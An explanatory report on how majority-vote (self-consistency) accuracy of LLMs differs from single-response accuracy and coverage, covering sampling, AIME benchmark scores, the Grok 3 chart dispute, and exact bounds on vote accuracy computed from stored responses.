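# What majority-vote accuracy hides about individual LLM responses

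## Repeated answers, majority votes and exact match

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. It may give different responses to the same question, so people who evaluate LLMs often collect many responses to each question. They then take the most common answer and mark it right or wrong against a reference answer. This procedure is called a majority vote, and the vote accuracy is the share of questions for which the most common answer is right.

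Vote accuracy is a good measure of a system that samples many responses and returns the most common answer, but most people who use a model get one response. Two models with the same vote accuracy can differ greatly in how often a single response is right, whether each model's wrong answers agree with one another, and how close those wrong answers are to the correct one.

### Why the same prompt gives different responses

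A model builds its response out of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model computes a raw score for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoder then picks a token, the token is added to the text, and the calculation runs again.

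Randomness normally enters at the pick. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how even the draw is. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

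Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a toy customer-service system that has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The columns below use the same scores at different temperatures, and the probabilities are rounded.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for details | 4% | 14% | 21% |
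| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next, so a different word early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

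An LLM can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in practice means greedy decoding. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post, the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

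The texts differed because the server processes requests from many users in batches. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order affects how the results are rounded. When the company fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were the same. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of graphics processors can also change responses, and the effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

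Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct. Whether they count as the same answer depends on the rule someone chooses for comparing them.

### Voting over reasoning paths

Until 2022, researchers generally used greedy decoding for questions with one right answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling instead. They started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out its working before the answer. Their method, self-consistency, samples many such responses, reads off the final answer from each, and returns the most common answer. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the final answers of $m$ responses, the winner is

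$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if response $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The vote ignores the working altogether.

In one example, a cyclist named Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The greedy response subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The hypothesis behind the method is that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones.

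Majority voting worked well on the models of the time. With 40 responses per question from Google's PaLM-540B, it raised accuracy on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The gap between a vote and an average sampled response can be wider, because sampled responses can be less accurate than greedy decoding. On AQuA, another set of maths problems, the smaller model UL2-20B was right 23.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 19.7% with a single sampled response.

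Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the response. With the probabilities adjusted for length, this gave 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as an unweighted vote. They also found that the share of responses agreeing with the winning answer rises with accuracy. That share, which most reports of vote accuracy omit, is therefore a rough measure of how much to trust the answer.

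The method has since gained other names. "Plurality voting" is the most exact, since the winning answer needs more votes than any other but not more than half of them. "Consensus@k" usually means the same thing with k votes. Wang and colleagues limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, because with free text someone must first decide when two responses agree.

### The basic measures on one question

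Suppose that, of ten sampled responses to the question about Henry, four end with "25", one with "25 miles", three with "40" and two with "45". (These counts are invented.) The reference answer is "25".

Four of the ten answers are correct under exact match, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines as requiring an answer to equal the reference as a string of characters. The same work defines a looser version, quasi-exact match, which ignores capitals, punctuation, spaces and articles but still rejects "25 miles". The rule Wang and colleagues use for arithmetic takes the first number after the words "The answer is", so it would accept "25 miles" and bring the total to five. For other tests, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses mathematical equivalence or F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. In this report, "exact match" means comparison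 after light clean-up, such as ignoring capitals and punctuation, which can still reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

If five of ten responses to a question are correct, the estimated success probability is 0.5. The success probability is the chance that a single response to that question is correct, for a given model, prompt and sampling settings. Averaging the estimates over all the questions in a test gives the single-response accuracy, which papers often call pass@1 or avg@k.

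The majority vote returns 25, which received five votes, while 40 received three and 45 received two. The question counts fully towards vote accuracy, just as it would if all ten answers had been 25. Majority voting also needs a rule for ties. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) break them at random in *Which Answers Agree?*, so a correct answer that ties with one other scores one half on average.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions on which at least one of k responses is correct. Henry's question is covered if we count all ten responses. If we pick two of the ten at random, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - \binom{5}{2}/\binom{10}{2}$, or 78%. For $k$ new, independent responses, each with probability $p$ of being correct, the chance is $1-(1-p)^k$. Coverage matters most where something can check the responses, such as a test suite for code, because a right answer among ten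 is of limited use to somebody who can't tell which one it is.

### From ten texts to one mark

Each measure keeps part of what the ten responses contained, and it is worth following the losses in order.

Keeping only the final answer discards the reasoning and any hedging in the response. A response that made one slip at the last step and a response that misunderstood the question can both end in "40". A right answer can also rest on faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues point to sampled responses that correctly say Albany, Georgia, is not the largest Albany in the United States but get the populations slightly wrong.

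Normalisation then determines which differently written answers count as the same. It drops wording, units and formatting. If it is too coarse, it can merge answers that differ in substance, and if it is too strict, it splits the vote for one answer among several spellings or finds no answer at all. Gui and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on the same stored responses from the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When they read the answers with a mathematical checker, vote accuracy with nine votes was 54.92%. When they kept only the last boxed expression, 36.50% of the responses had no usable answer and vote accuracy fell to 37.36%.

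Normalisation gives a count for each answer: five for 25, three for 40 and two for 45. The counts no longer show which text led to which answer, but voting doesn't need that information. They are enough to work out the success probability, the winner, the runner-up and the spread of the errors.

Evaluators usually summarize the responses in one of two ways. Some record the number correct, such as "five out of ten". That is enough to calculate single-response accuracy and coverage, but it doesn't show whether the wrong answers agreed. If all five wrong answers had been 40, the vote would have been a tie. The number correct therefore doesn't always determine the vote, although Gui and colleagues derive bounds on it.

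Others keep only the winning answer, "25", so a vote of five to three to two looks the same as a unanimous one. Comparing the winner with the reference answer reduces it to a single mark, right or wrong. This loses little when the winner is right, but when it is wrong, the mark doesn't show what the answer was, and 26 would score the same zero as 4,000. Averaging the marks over the test then hides which questions the model got right.

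### Three models with the same vote accuracy

In a hypothetical test, three models each answer five questions ten times. The numbers under each question show how many of a model's ten responses were correct.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Vote accuracy | Single-response accuracy | Coverage with ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
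| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 38% | 100% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 60% | 76% | 100% |

Model A is always right on three questions and never right on the other two. Voting changes nothing, and all three measures agree.

Model B is correct in only 19 of its 50 responses. On the first three questions, each wrong answer appears only once, so four or five correct responses are enough to win the vote. On each of the last two, one wrong answer beats the correct one by four votes to three. No more than half of Model B's responses are right on any question. A user who asks it a question once will get a wrong answer more often than not, but its majority-vote accuracy is still 60%.

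Model C matches Model A on the first three questions. On each of the last two, four of its ten responses are correct, but the other six give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote. Model C has 38 correct responses out of 50, twice as many as Model B and eight more than Model A, but those extra eight do not raise its majority-vote accuracy.

With a vote accuracy of 60%, at most 76% of a model's responses here could be correct, leaving ties aside, because a correct answer that loses a vote among ten responses can have at most four votes. The minimum is 12%, which occurs when three questions each get two correct responses and eight wrong ones that all differ, and the remaining two questions get no correct responses.

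At least one real model resembles Model B. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 responses to each problem in MATH-500 from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A single response was right about 27% of the time, the majority vote was right on 45% of the problems, and coverage was 88%. The model was more likely than not to answer correctly on only 20% of the problems. So more than half of the vote's accuracy came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where no single wrong answer got more votes than the right one.

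Model B's result on the fourth question is less certain than the example makes it look, because a vote of four to three among only ten responses could easily go the other way in another ten. If the true probabilities were 40% for the leading wrong answer and 30% for the right one, with the rest scattered, the right answer would win roughly a third of the time. Model A's results would hardly change with another ten responses.

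### Where the vote settles

With more responses, this kind of luck matters less. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the model's most probable answer ends up with the most votes, whether or not it is correct.

The "most probable" answer is the one with the highest total probability across all the reasoning paths that end in it. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses this sum in its proof. Many individually unlikely paths to 25 can have a higher total probability than one likely path to 40, which is how a vote can correct a greedy response.

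How fast the vote settles depends on the lead of the top answer. Call that lead $\gamma$, the difference in probability between the most probable answer and the runner-up, and let there be $M$ possible answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among $K$ independent responses returns the most probable answer with probability at least

$$1 - (M-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

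The proof compares the leader with one rival at a time. Each response scores +1 if it gives the leader, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is at least $\gamma$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its mean. It implies that $K$ such scores add up to zero or less with probability at most $e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$. Adding this bound over the $M-1$ rivals gives the formula. The exponent depends on the square of the lead, so halving the lead requires about four times as many votes for the same guarantee.

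An answer can therefore win with a small share of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 20% and each of sixteen wrong answers with a probability of 5%. Among a hundred responses, the right answer will get about 20 votes and each wrong answer about 5, so the vote will almost always pick the right answer even though a single response has an 80% chance of being wrong.

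A right answer can lose the vote even when it is common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 55%. A vote among ten responses, with ties broken at random, picks the right answer 38% of the time, a vote among a hundred about 16%, and a vote among a thousand less than 0.1%. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason (the mode is the most common value). It also reports that on 6.6% of MATH-500 problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but a more frequent wrong answer outvoted it.

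When the right answer is the most likely one, adding responses makes the majority vote more accurate, but the improvement can be slow. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate that with two possible answers and a 60% chance that each response is correct, it takes 40 responses for the vote to reach 90% accuracy.

As responses are added, vote accuracy over a whole test approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. In their Llama data, vote accuracy had roughly reached it after 64 responses, while coverage was still rising. If a wrong answer is the most probable but the correct one has a nonzero probability, adding responses moves coverage towards 100% and the vote's chance of being correct towards zero.

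Changing the sampling temperature changes the probabilities of the answers. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) finds that this affects both the accuracy at which a majority vote settles and how soon it gets there. More varied responses do not necessarily improve the vote. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added varied instructions to the prompts of a programming test, which raised coverage with 100 responses from 82% to 90%. Their analysis and experiments also found that such gains can disappear under a majority vote.

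## Competition mathematics: the single-answer score and the consensus score

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. Each year it has two exams of 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so votes are easy to count and answers are easy to mark. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, grades AIME answers by exact match.

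Several AI developers have published both single-response accuracy (pass@1) and vote accuracy with 64 responses (cons@64) for the AIME. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 contest with one response per problem and 83% with a vote among 64. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published both scores for R1-Zero, a model whose reasoning it had trained purely by reinforcement learning, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The figures for o1-mini below also come from DeepSeek, and the rest come from OpenAI.

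| Model | One response | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% |

o1 leads R1-Zero by 3.4 points with one response and trails it by 3.4 points with a vote. Both gaps are small, equal to about one problem out of 30. The vote was right on 26 problems for R1-Zero and 25 for o1. Another table in *DeepSeek-R1*, which tracks the model's development, gives R1-Zero 77.9% for a single response, which would put it ahead of o1 on both measures. The absolute scores also need some caution because Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, meaning that the problems may have been in the models' training data.

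OpenAI also drew 1,000 responses per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted the top one, which was right 93% of the time. A selection method can only return a right answer that is among the candidates, so o1's coverage with 1,000 responses was at least 93%. On roughly three of the 30 problems, then, the right answer was among the 1,000 responses but had not won the majority vote over 64.

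### What the gap implies

Majority voting can only beat a single response if some responses are wrong on problems where the vote is right. The two scores set a minimum for how often that happens. Let $s$ be the single-response accuracy and $v$ the vote accuracy. Let $a$ be the average success probability on the problems the vote gets right, and $b$ the average on those it gets wrong. Then

$$s = v\,a + (1-v)\,b.$$

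Since $b$ can't be negative, $a$ is at most $s/v$. For R1-Zero that is 71.0/86.7, or 82%. So even on the problems it gets right by voting, at least 18% of its single responses are wrong. For o1 the minimum is about 11%. (This assumes that both scores describe the same responses, or enough responses for the difference not to matter.)

The two scores don't determine how the errors are spread over the problems. R1-Zero's scores would fit a model that is right 82% of the time on 26 problems and never on the other four. They would also fit a model that is always right on 20 problems, never right on four, and right 22% of the time on the remaining six, where its wrong answers vary too much for any one of them to outvote the right answer. A student using the first model would sometimes get a wrong answer on any of the 26 problems, while a student using the second could rely on it completely for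 20 problems but would usually get a wrong answer on the six.

A small gap between the single-answer and consensus scores is also ambiguous. The model may give the same answer to a problem nearly every time, or voting may raise its accuracy on some problems and lower it on others.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025 the two kinds of score became the subject of a public argument. Elon Musk's company xAI had just launched Grok 3 and tested it on that year's AIME, then a week old. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the launch post, the company reported 93.3% for Grok 3 with its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The smaller Grok 3 mini reached 90.8%, also with 64 votes. As Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* recounts, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing these scores with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini (high), which was a single-response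 score. ("High" is a setting for how much the model reasons.)

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's practice. His reply has some merit, since OpenAI's chart for o1 had solid bars for single responses and a shaded extension for the vote of 64. xAI had also named its method and published single-response scores for both of its models. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode and without 64 votes, beat o3-mini (high) on the previous year's AIME and on two other tests.

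Data Phoenix did not accept the parallel between OpenAI's comparison and xAI's. OpenAI mixed the two measures to show that o3-mini (high) with one response outperformed the older o1 (medium) even when o1 had 64 votes, whereas xAI gave the extra votes to the models that won its comparison.

The scores that Data Phoenix collected for AIME 2025 allow a fairer ranking:

| Model | One response | Vote of 64 |
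|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | no score given |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

The mixed comparison ranked Grok 3 first, Grok 3 mini second and o3-mini (high) last. The order reverses when each model gives one response. Of xAI's two models, Grok 3 mini scores higher with a single response, but Grok 3 scores higher with a vote.

Some of these differences are within sampling error. The 86.6% came from MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues' project for testing models on new contests. It draws four responses per problem, or 120 in total for the AIME, and reports the average. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of a score $\hat p$ from $N$ responses as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/N$, which here gives a 95% margin of about six points either way. o3-mini (high) leads Grok 3 mini by less than that. Its nine-point lead over Grok 3 is more convincing, but not conclusive.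 Grok 3 mini's figure has some independent support, since a MathArena table reproduced in *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) gives it 81.7%.

There is no vote score for o3-mini (high), and one can't be calculated from its single-response accuracy of 86.6%. A right answer can lose the vote with up to half of the responses, so the vote accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 100%.

### More votes, and when to stop

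Success rates for each problem would answer many of the questions that two averages leave open. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) published these rates for two models on AIME 2025 in *Best-of-∞*. They collected at least 80 responses per problem from each of 11 open-weight models and estimated the accuracy that a majority vote would reach with unlimited responses. The table shows results for three of the models, with coverage for comparison.

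| Model | One response | Vote of 5 | Unlimited votes | Coverage with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 92.7% |

Taking the majority answer from five responses raises the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, by 11 points, and adding more responses raises it by fewer than five more. With enough responses, it matches Alibaba's Qwen3-30B at 90.0%, but its single responses are wrong almost twice as often. The single-response accuracies may be slightly too high, because Komiyama and colleagues removed responses from which they couldn't extract an answer.

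The 90.0% means that GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer was right on 27 of the 30 problems. All 85 responses were correct on five of these, and between 53% and 99% were correct on another 20. On the remaining two, problems 28 and 13, 42% and 20% of responses were correct, respectively.

The three lost problems also differ in how often the model got them right. It gave the right answer in 14 of 85 responses to problem 30, in three to problem 14 and in none to problem 15. Its most common answer to problem 15 was 147, but the right answer is 735. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, also never got that problem right in 160 attempts, and its most common answer was 147 too.

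Drawing 80 responses to every problem is wasteful when the first few all agree. Komiyama and colleagues therefore propose a rule for stopping early. After each response, the rule compares two hypotheses: that the current leader is the model's most probable answer, and that it isn't. The comparison starts from the answer counts $N_1 \ge N_2 \ge \dots \ge N_s$ for the $s$ different answers seen so far. In the experiments, the method adds one to each count and reserves a small weight of 0.3 for answers that haven't appeared yet. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of answer probabilities is. The program draws 1,000 sets from it and records the share $P$ in which the current leader has the highest probability. The strength of the evidence is then the Bayes factor,

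$$\mathrm{BF} \approx s\,\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The factor $s$ accounts for the fact that, before any counting, one answer among many is less likely to be the true leader. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or, in the experiments, after 100 responses. With a threshold of 30, one of the values in the study, sampling stops if the first two responses agree, because the formula gives about 37. If only two of the first three agree, the formula gives about 4 and sampling continues.

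On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of three responses per problem under this rule to match a fixed vote of ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote of a hundred. The reduction in generated text was smaller, because problems where sampling stops early tend to have shorter responses. Komiyama and colleagues also prove that with a high enough threshold and maximum, the rule returns the model's most probable answer, provided no other answer is equally probable. On problem 15, the most probable answer is 147, which is wrong.

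### When the system votes

Vote accuracy is worth reporting because some systems vote. If a product draws 64 responses and shows only the most common answer, the user never sees the losing answers, so how often the individual responses were wrong matters very little to the user. Vote accuracy is the chance of getting a right answer from that product, averaged over the test, and single-response accuracy would usually understate it.

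Designers who judge such a system by its single responses could also end up building a worse one. Komiyama and colleagues tried a mixed vote in which 70% of the responses came from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from the weaker Phi-4-reasoning. Based on the two models' averages, a single response from this mixture would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-OSS-20B alone. But Phi-4-reasoning's most common answer to problem 30 is correct, and with unlimited responses the mixed vote reaches 93.3%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

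Voting is also hard to beat when nothing can check the answers. With five responses from GPT-OSS-20B to each AIME 2025 problem, voting scored 85.4%. Having the model judge the candidates in pairs scored 82.9%, and the best of three reward models, which are trained to score responses, scored 80.0%. It is fair to object that 64 responses take far more computing than one. But some participants in the Grok 3 dispute pointed out that a benchmark comparison is fair only if it accounts for computing budgets, which also applies to comparisons of single responses. A cheap model with many votes may be a better purchase than an expensive model with one response, and a stopping rule makes the votes cheaper.

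All this supports reporting vote accuracy for the system people use, with the number of votes it takes. A product that runs GPT-OSS-20B five times and takes a vote scores about 85% on this test, regardless of what the model could score with unlimited votes. The argument also requires answers that a program can count, such as whole numbers. A program usually can't count votes for a letter or a travel plan, and a person who asks for one in an ordinary chat gets a single response. In the Grok 3 launch post, xAI told users to "just press the Think button" but didn't say that this would trigger 64 responses and a vote. For anyone who got one response, the relevant AIME score was 77.3%.

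Labels such as pass@1 and cons@64 are harder to apply when a product combines several attempts. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy uses multiple agents, and Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports its results separately from those of the ordinary Grok 4. In a later article, Scientific American describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in an "opaque" framework. An evaluator who sends such a system one question gets one answer and can reasonably call the result pass@1. That score is right for someone paying for the same system, but it doesn't measure the success probability of any single model inside it.

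## The same number of correct answers, different votes

The number of correct responses to a question is enough to calculate coverage, but a majority vote also depends on whether the wrong responses agree with one another. Gui and colleagues worked out how much this agreement can affect the vote, assuming that all correct responses to a question reduce to a single answer.

In their opening example, eight of the 20 stored responses to a question are correct, and the vote is among nine of the 20, drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they give 12 different answers. In both cases, a single response drawn at random has a 40% chance of being right.

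### Five responses and three votes

A smaller example shows where such a difference comes from. With five responses, two correct and three wrong, there are ten ways to draw three for a vote. Three of these draws contain both correct responses, six contain one, and one contains none.

The correct answer wins by two votes to one in the three draws that include both correct responses, and loses in the one draw that includes neither. The other six draws have one correct response and two wrong ones. If the wrong responses agree, they win two to one, so the correct answer wins only three draws in ten, or 30%. If they differ, the result is a three-way tie, and a random tie-break picks the correct answer a third of the time. On average, this adds two wins from the six draws, for a total of five in ten, or 50%.

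The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the same counts for a pool of any size. Let $n$ be the number of stored responses, $c$ the number that are correct and $k$ the number of votes. If $R$ is the number of correct responses in the draw, then

$$P(R=r)=\frac{\binom{c}{r}\binom{n-c}{k-r}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For nine votes from the pool of 20, there are 167,960 possible draws.

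| Correct responses drawn | Number of draws | If the wrong responses agree | If they all differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | loses | loses |
| 1 | 3,960 | loses | nine-way tie |
| 2 | 22,176 | loses | wins |
| 3 | 51,744 | loses | wins |
| 4 | 55,440 | loses | wins |
| 5 or more | 34,420 | wins | wins |

When the wrong responses all agree, the correct answer wins 34,420 draws, or 20.5% of the total. When they all differ, it wins 163,780 draws outright and a ninth of the 3,960 ties, which together make 97.8%. More than three quarters of the draws contain two, three or four correct responses, and in all of those the result depends on whether the wrong ones agree.

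### The lowest and highest possible vote accuracy

Gui and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the wrong answers can give a result outside these two. For any $n$, $c$ and $k$, and as long as every response casts a vote, the expected vote accuracy lies between

$$L = P(R>k/2)+\tfrac12 P(R=k/2)$$

and

$$B = P(R\ge 2)+\tfrac1k P(R=1).$$

The bounds are sharp, meaning that some arrangement reaches each of them exactly.

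The proof starts with a single draw. Merging two different wrong answers doesn't change the correct answer's vote count, and the leading wrong answer ends up with at least as many votes as before, so merging never helps the correct answer. Repeated merging leaves a single wrong answer, which gives the lower bound. Splitting wrong answers never hurts the correct one, and repeating it until every wrong response is different gives the upper bound. Because both bounds hold for each draw, they also hold for the average over all draws.

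### Answer options and invalid responses

Twelve wrong responses can't all differ on a multiple-choice question with four options. The best case for the correct answer is then an even split, with four responses for each wrong option. Gui and colleagues show this by moving one response at a time from a larger wrong group to a smaller one, which never lowers the vote accuracy. For the pool of 20 responses, a limit on the number of possible answers leaves the lower bound alone and reduces the upper one:

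| Possible answers, including the correct one | Lowest vote accuracy | Highest vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 20.5% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 20.5% | 92.2% |
| No limit | 20.5% | 97.8% |

With two possible answers, as in a yes-or-no task, all the wrong responses agree and the number correct settles the matter.

Some responses are invalid, meaning they contain no usable answer, perhaps because the model ran out of space before finishing. An invalid response counts as wrong on its own, but in a vote it takes up one of the $k$ places without supporting any answer. In the pool of five, if all three wrong responses were invalid, the correct answer would win every draw that contained it, or nine out of ten. An evaluation log that doesn't separate invalid responses from wrong answers therefore leaves a range of 30% to 90%. If the log does separate them, the range is 30% to 50%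 when none of the three is invalid and 50% to 56.7% when exactly one is.

To calculate the bounds in general, Gui and colleagues work out how likely each number of valid votes is, find the bounds for that number, and take the weighted average.

### When correct answers split

The bounds can fail if correct responses are counted as different answers. On one algebra problem, four correct responses from a small maths model gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and the normalisation rule treated these as different answers. Suppose three of ten responses give 11/2, three give 5.5 and four give 6. Six are correct, so the lower bound for a vote of all ten is 100%, but 6 wins the vote.

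For this reason, Gui and colleagues excluded 287 of their 17,544 main sets of responses from the analysis of bounds. The problem was more common in the small maths model's responses to MATH-500, where correct responses were split among several answers on 123 of the 500 questions. It can arise even more easily with names and other free-text answers.

### Counting every possible vote

If a log includes the answer counts, the bounds are unnecessary. Gui and colleagues define Plurality-U as the average result of a vote over every possible draw of $k$ stored responses. Their procedure counts the draws in groups, because going through them one by one is rarely practical. For example, there are about 232 billion ways to choose nine responses from 80.

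In the invented example about Henry's bicycle ride, five responses gave the right answer of 25, three gave 40 and two gave 45. There are 252 ways to draw five of these ten responses for a vote. The procedure handles each possible number of correct votes separately. For each, it adds the wrong answers one at a time, tracking how many votes they have taken and how many of them tie with the correct answer. It discards any selection in which a wrong answer has more votes than the correct one.

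The case of two correct votes needs the most work. There are ten ways to choose the two correct responses, and three places are left for wrong ones. The procedure starts with the answer 40. It can take none, one or two of the three responses, but not all three, because 40 would then win. The answer 45 has to fill the remaining places:

- With no votes for 40, there would have to be three for 45, but only two responses gave that answer.
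- With one vote for 40, both responses for 45 are needed. There are three ways to do this, and 45 ties with 25.
- With two votes for 40, one response for 45 is needed. There are three ways to choose the first two and two ways to choose the last, so six in all, and 40 ties with 25.

That makes nine selections, each worth half a win. Multiplied by the ten ways of choosing the correct responses, they add 45 wins.

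The correct answer also wins all 100 draws with three correct votes, all 25 with four, and the single draw with five. With one correct vote, the other four votes are split between only two wrong answers, so at least one of them gets two or more and the correct answer loses. In total, the correct answer wins 171 of the 252 draws, or 67.9%. The number of correct answers alone would only narrow the vote accuracy to between 50.0% and 91.7%.

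In general, let $D_r(s,t)$ be the number of ways to choose $s$ wrong responses so that no wrong answer has more than $r$ votes and exactly $t$ wrong answers have $r$. Then

$$U=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{r=1}^{\min(c,k)}\binom{c}{r}\sum_{t}\frac{D_r(k-r,t)}{t+1}.$$

The division by $t+1$ accounts for ties. If correct responses fall under several answers, a variant of the formula multiplies each answer's chance of winning by the share of that answer's responses that are correct.

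The usual approximation averages the results of a few thousand random draws. With 2,000 draws, the typical error in Gui and colleagues' tests was between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points, and the exact calculation was faster in 14 of 15 settings. The exception was a vote among 33 responses on problems where the model gave many different answers, because the exact calculation then has to track more combinations.

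Plurality-U is exact for the stored responses. It is also an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of a vote among $k$ new responses if the stored responses are independent and come from the same model with the same prompt and settings. None of the datasets that Gui and colleagues used records random seeds, so nobody can check from the logs whether the responses are independent.

### Bounds on real responses

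Most of the data come from the 1,403,520 responses released with *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The responses are from 24 model configurations, with 80 responses per question from each. Twenty configurations answered 120 competition maths problems. The other four answered 186 newer competition problems and 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test covering graduate-level subjects from aquaculture to mathematics. Most of the SuperGPQA questions have ten options.

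Gui and colleagues calculated the exact accuracy of a nine-response vote on SuperGPQA. They also calculated the range they could have narrowed it to if the log had recorded less. The last two columns give the width of that range in percentage points.

| Model | Exact vote accuracy | Width from right and wrong marks only | Width with invalid responses and number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.0% | 16.3 | 7.8 |
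| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 47.7% | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 45.5% | 28.4 | 12.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 39.1% | 33.5 | 14.0 |

The count of invalid responses accounts for most of the narrowing, reducing the widths to between 11.4 and 21.5 points on its own. Even with both extra pieces of information, the ranges are wide compared with the differences between settings, such as the 2.2-point lead of high effort over medium effort.

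Hariri and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B, at high effort, got 341 of the 3,600 questions right in all 80 responses and 650 wrong in all 80. The result of a vote on any of those 991 questions is certain, so all of the uncertainty comes from the other 2,609.

In practice, wrong answers are neither all the same nor all different. The correct answer often wins with half of the responses or fewer. Across 104 combinations of model and test, Gui and colleagues found that vote accuracy was typically 5.8 percentage points higher than the share of votes in which more than half of the responses were correct.

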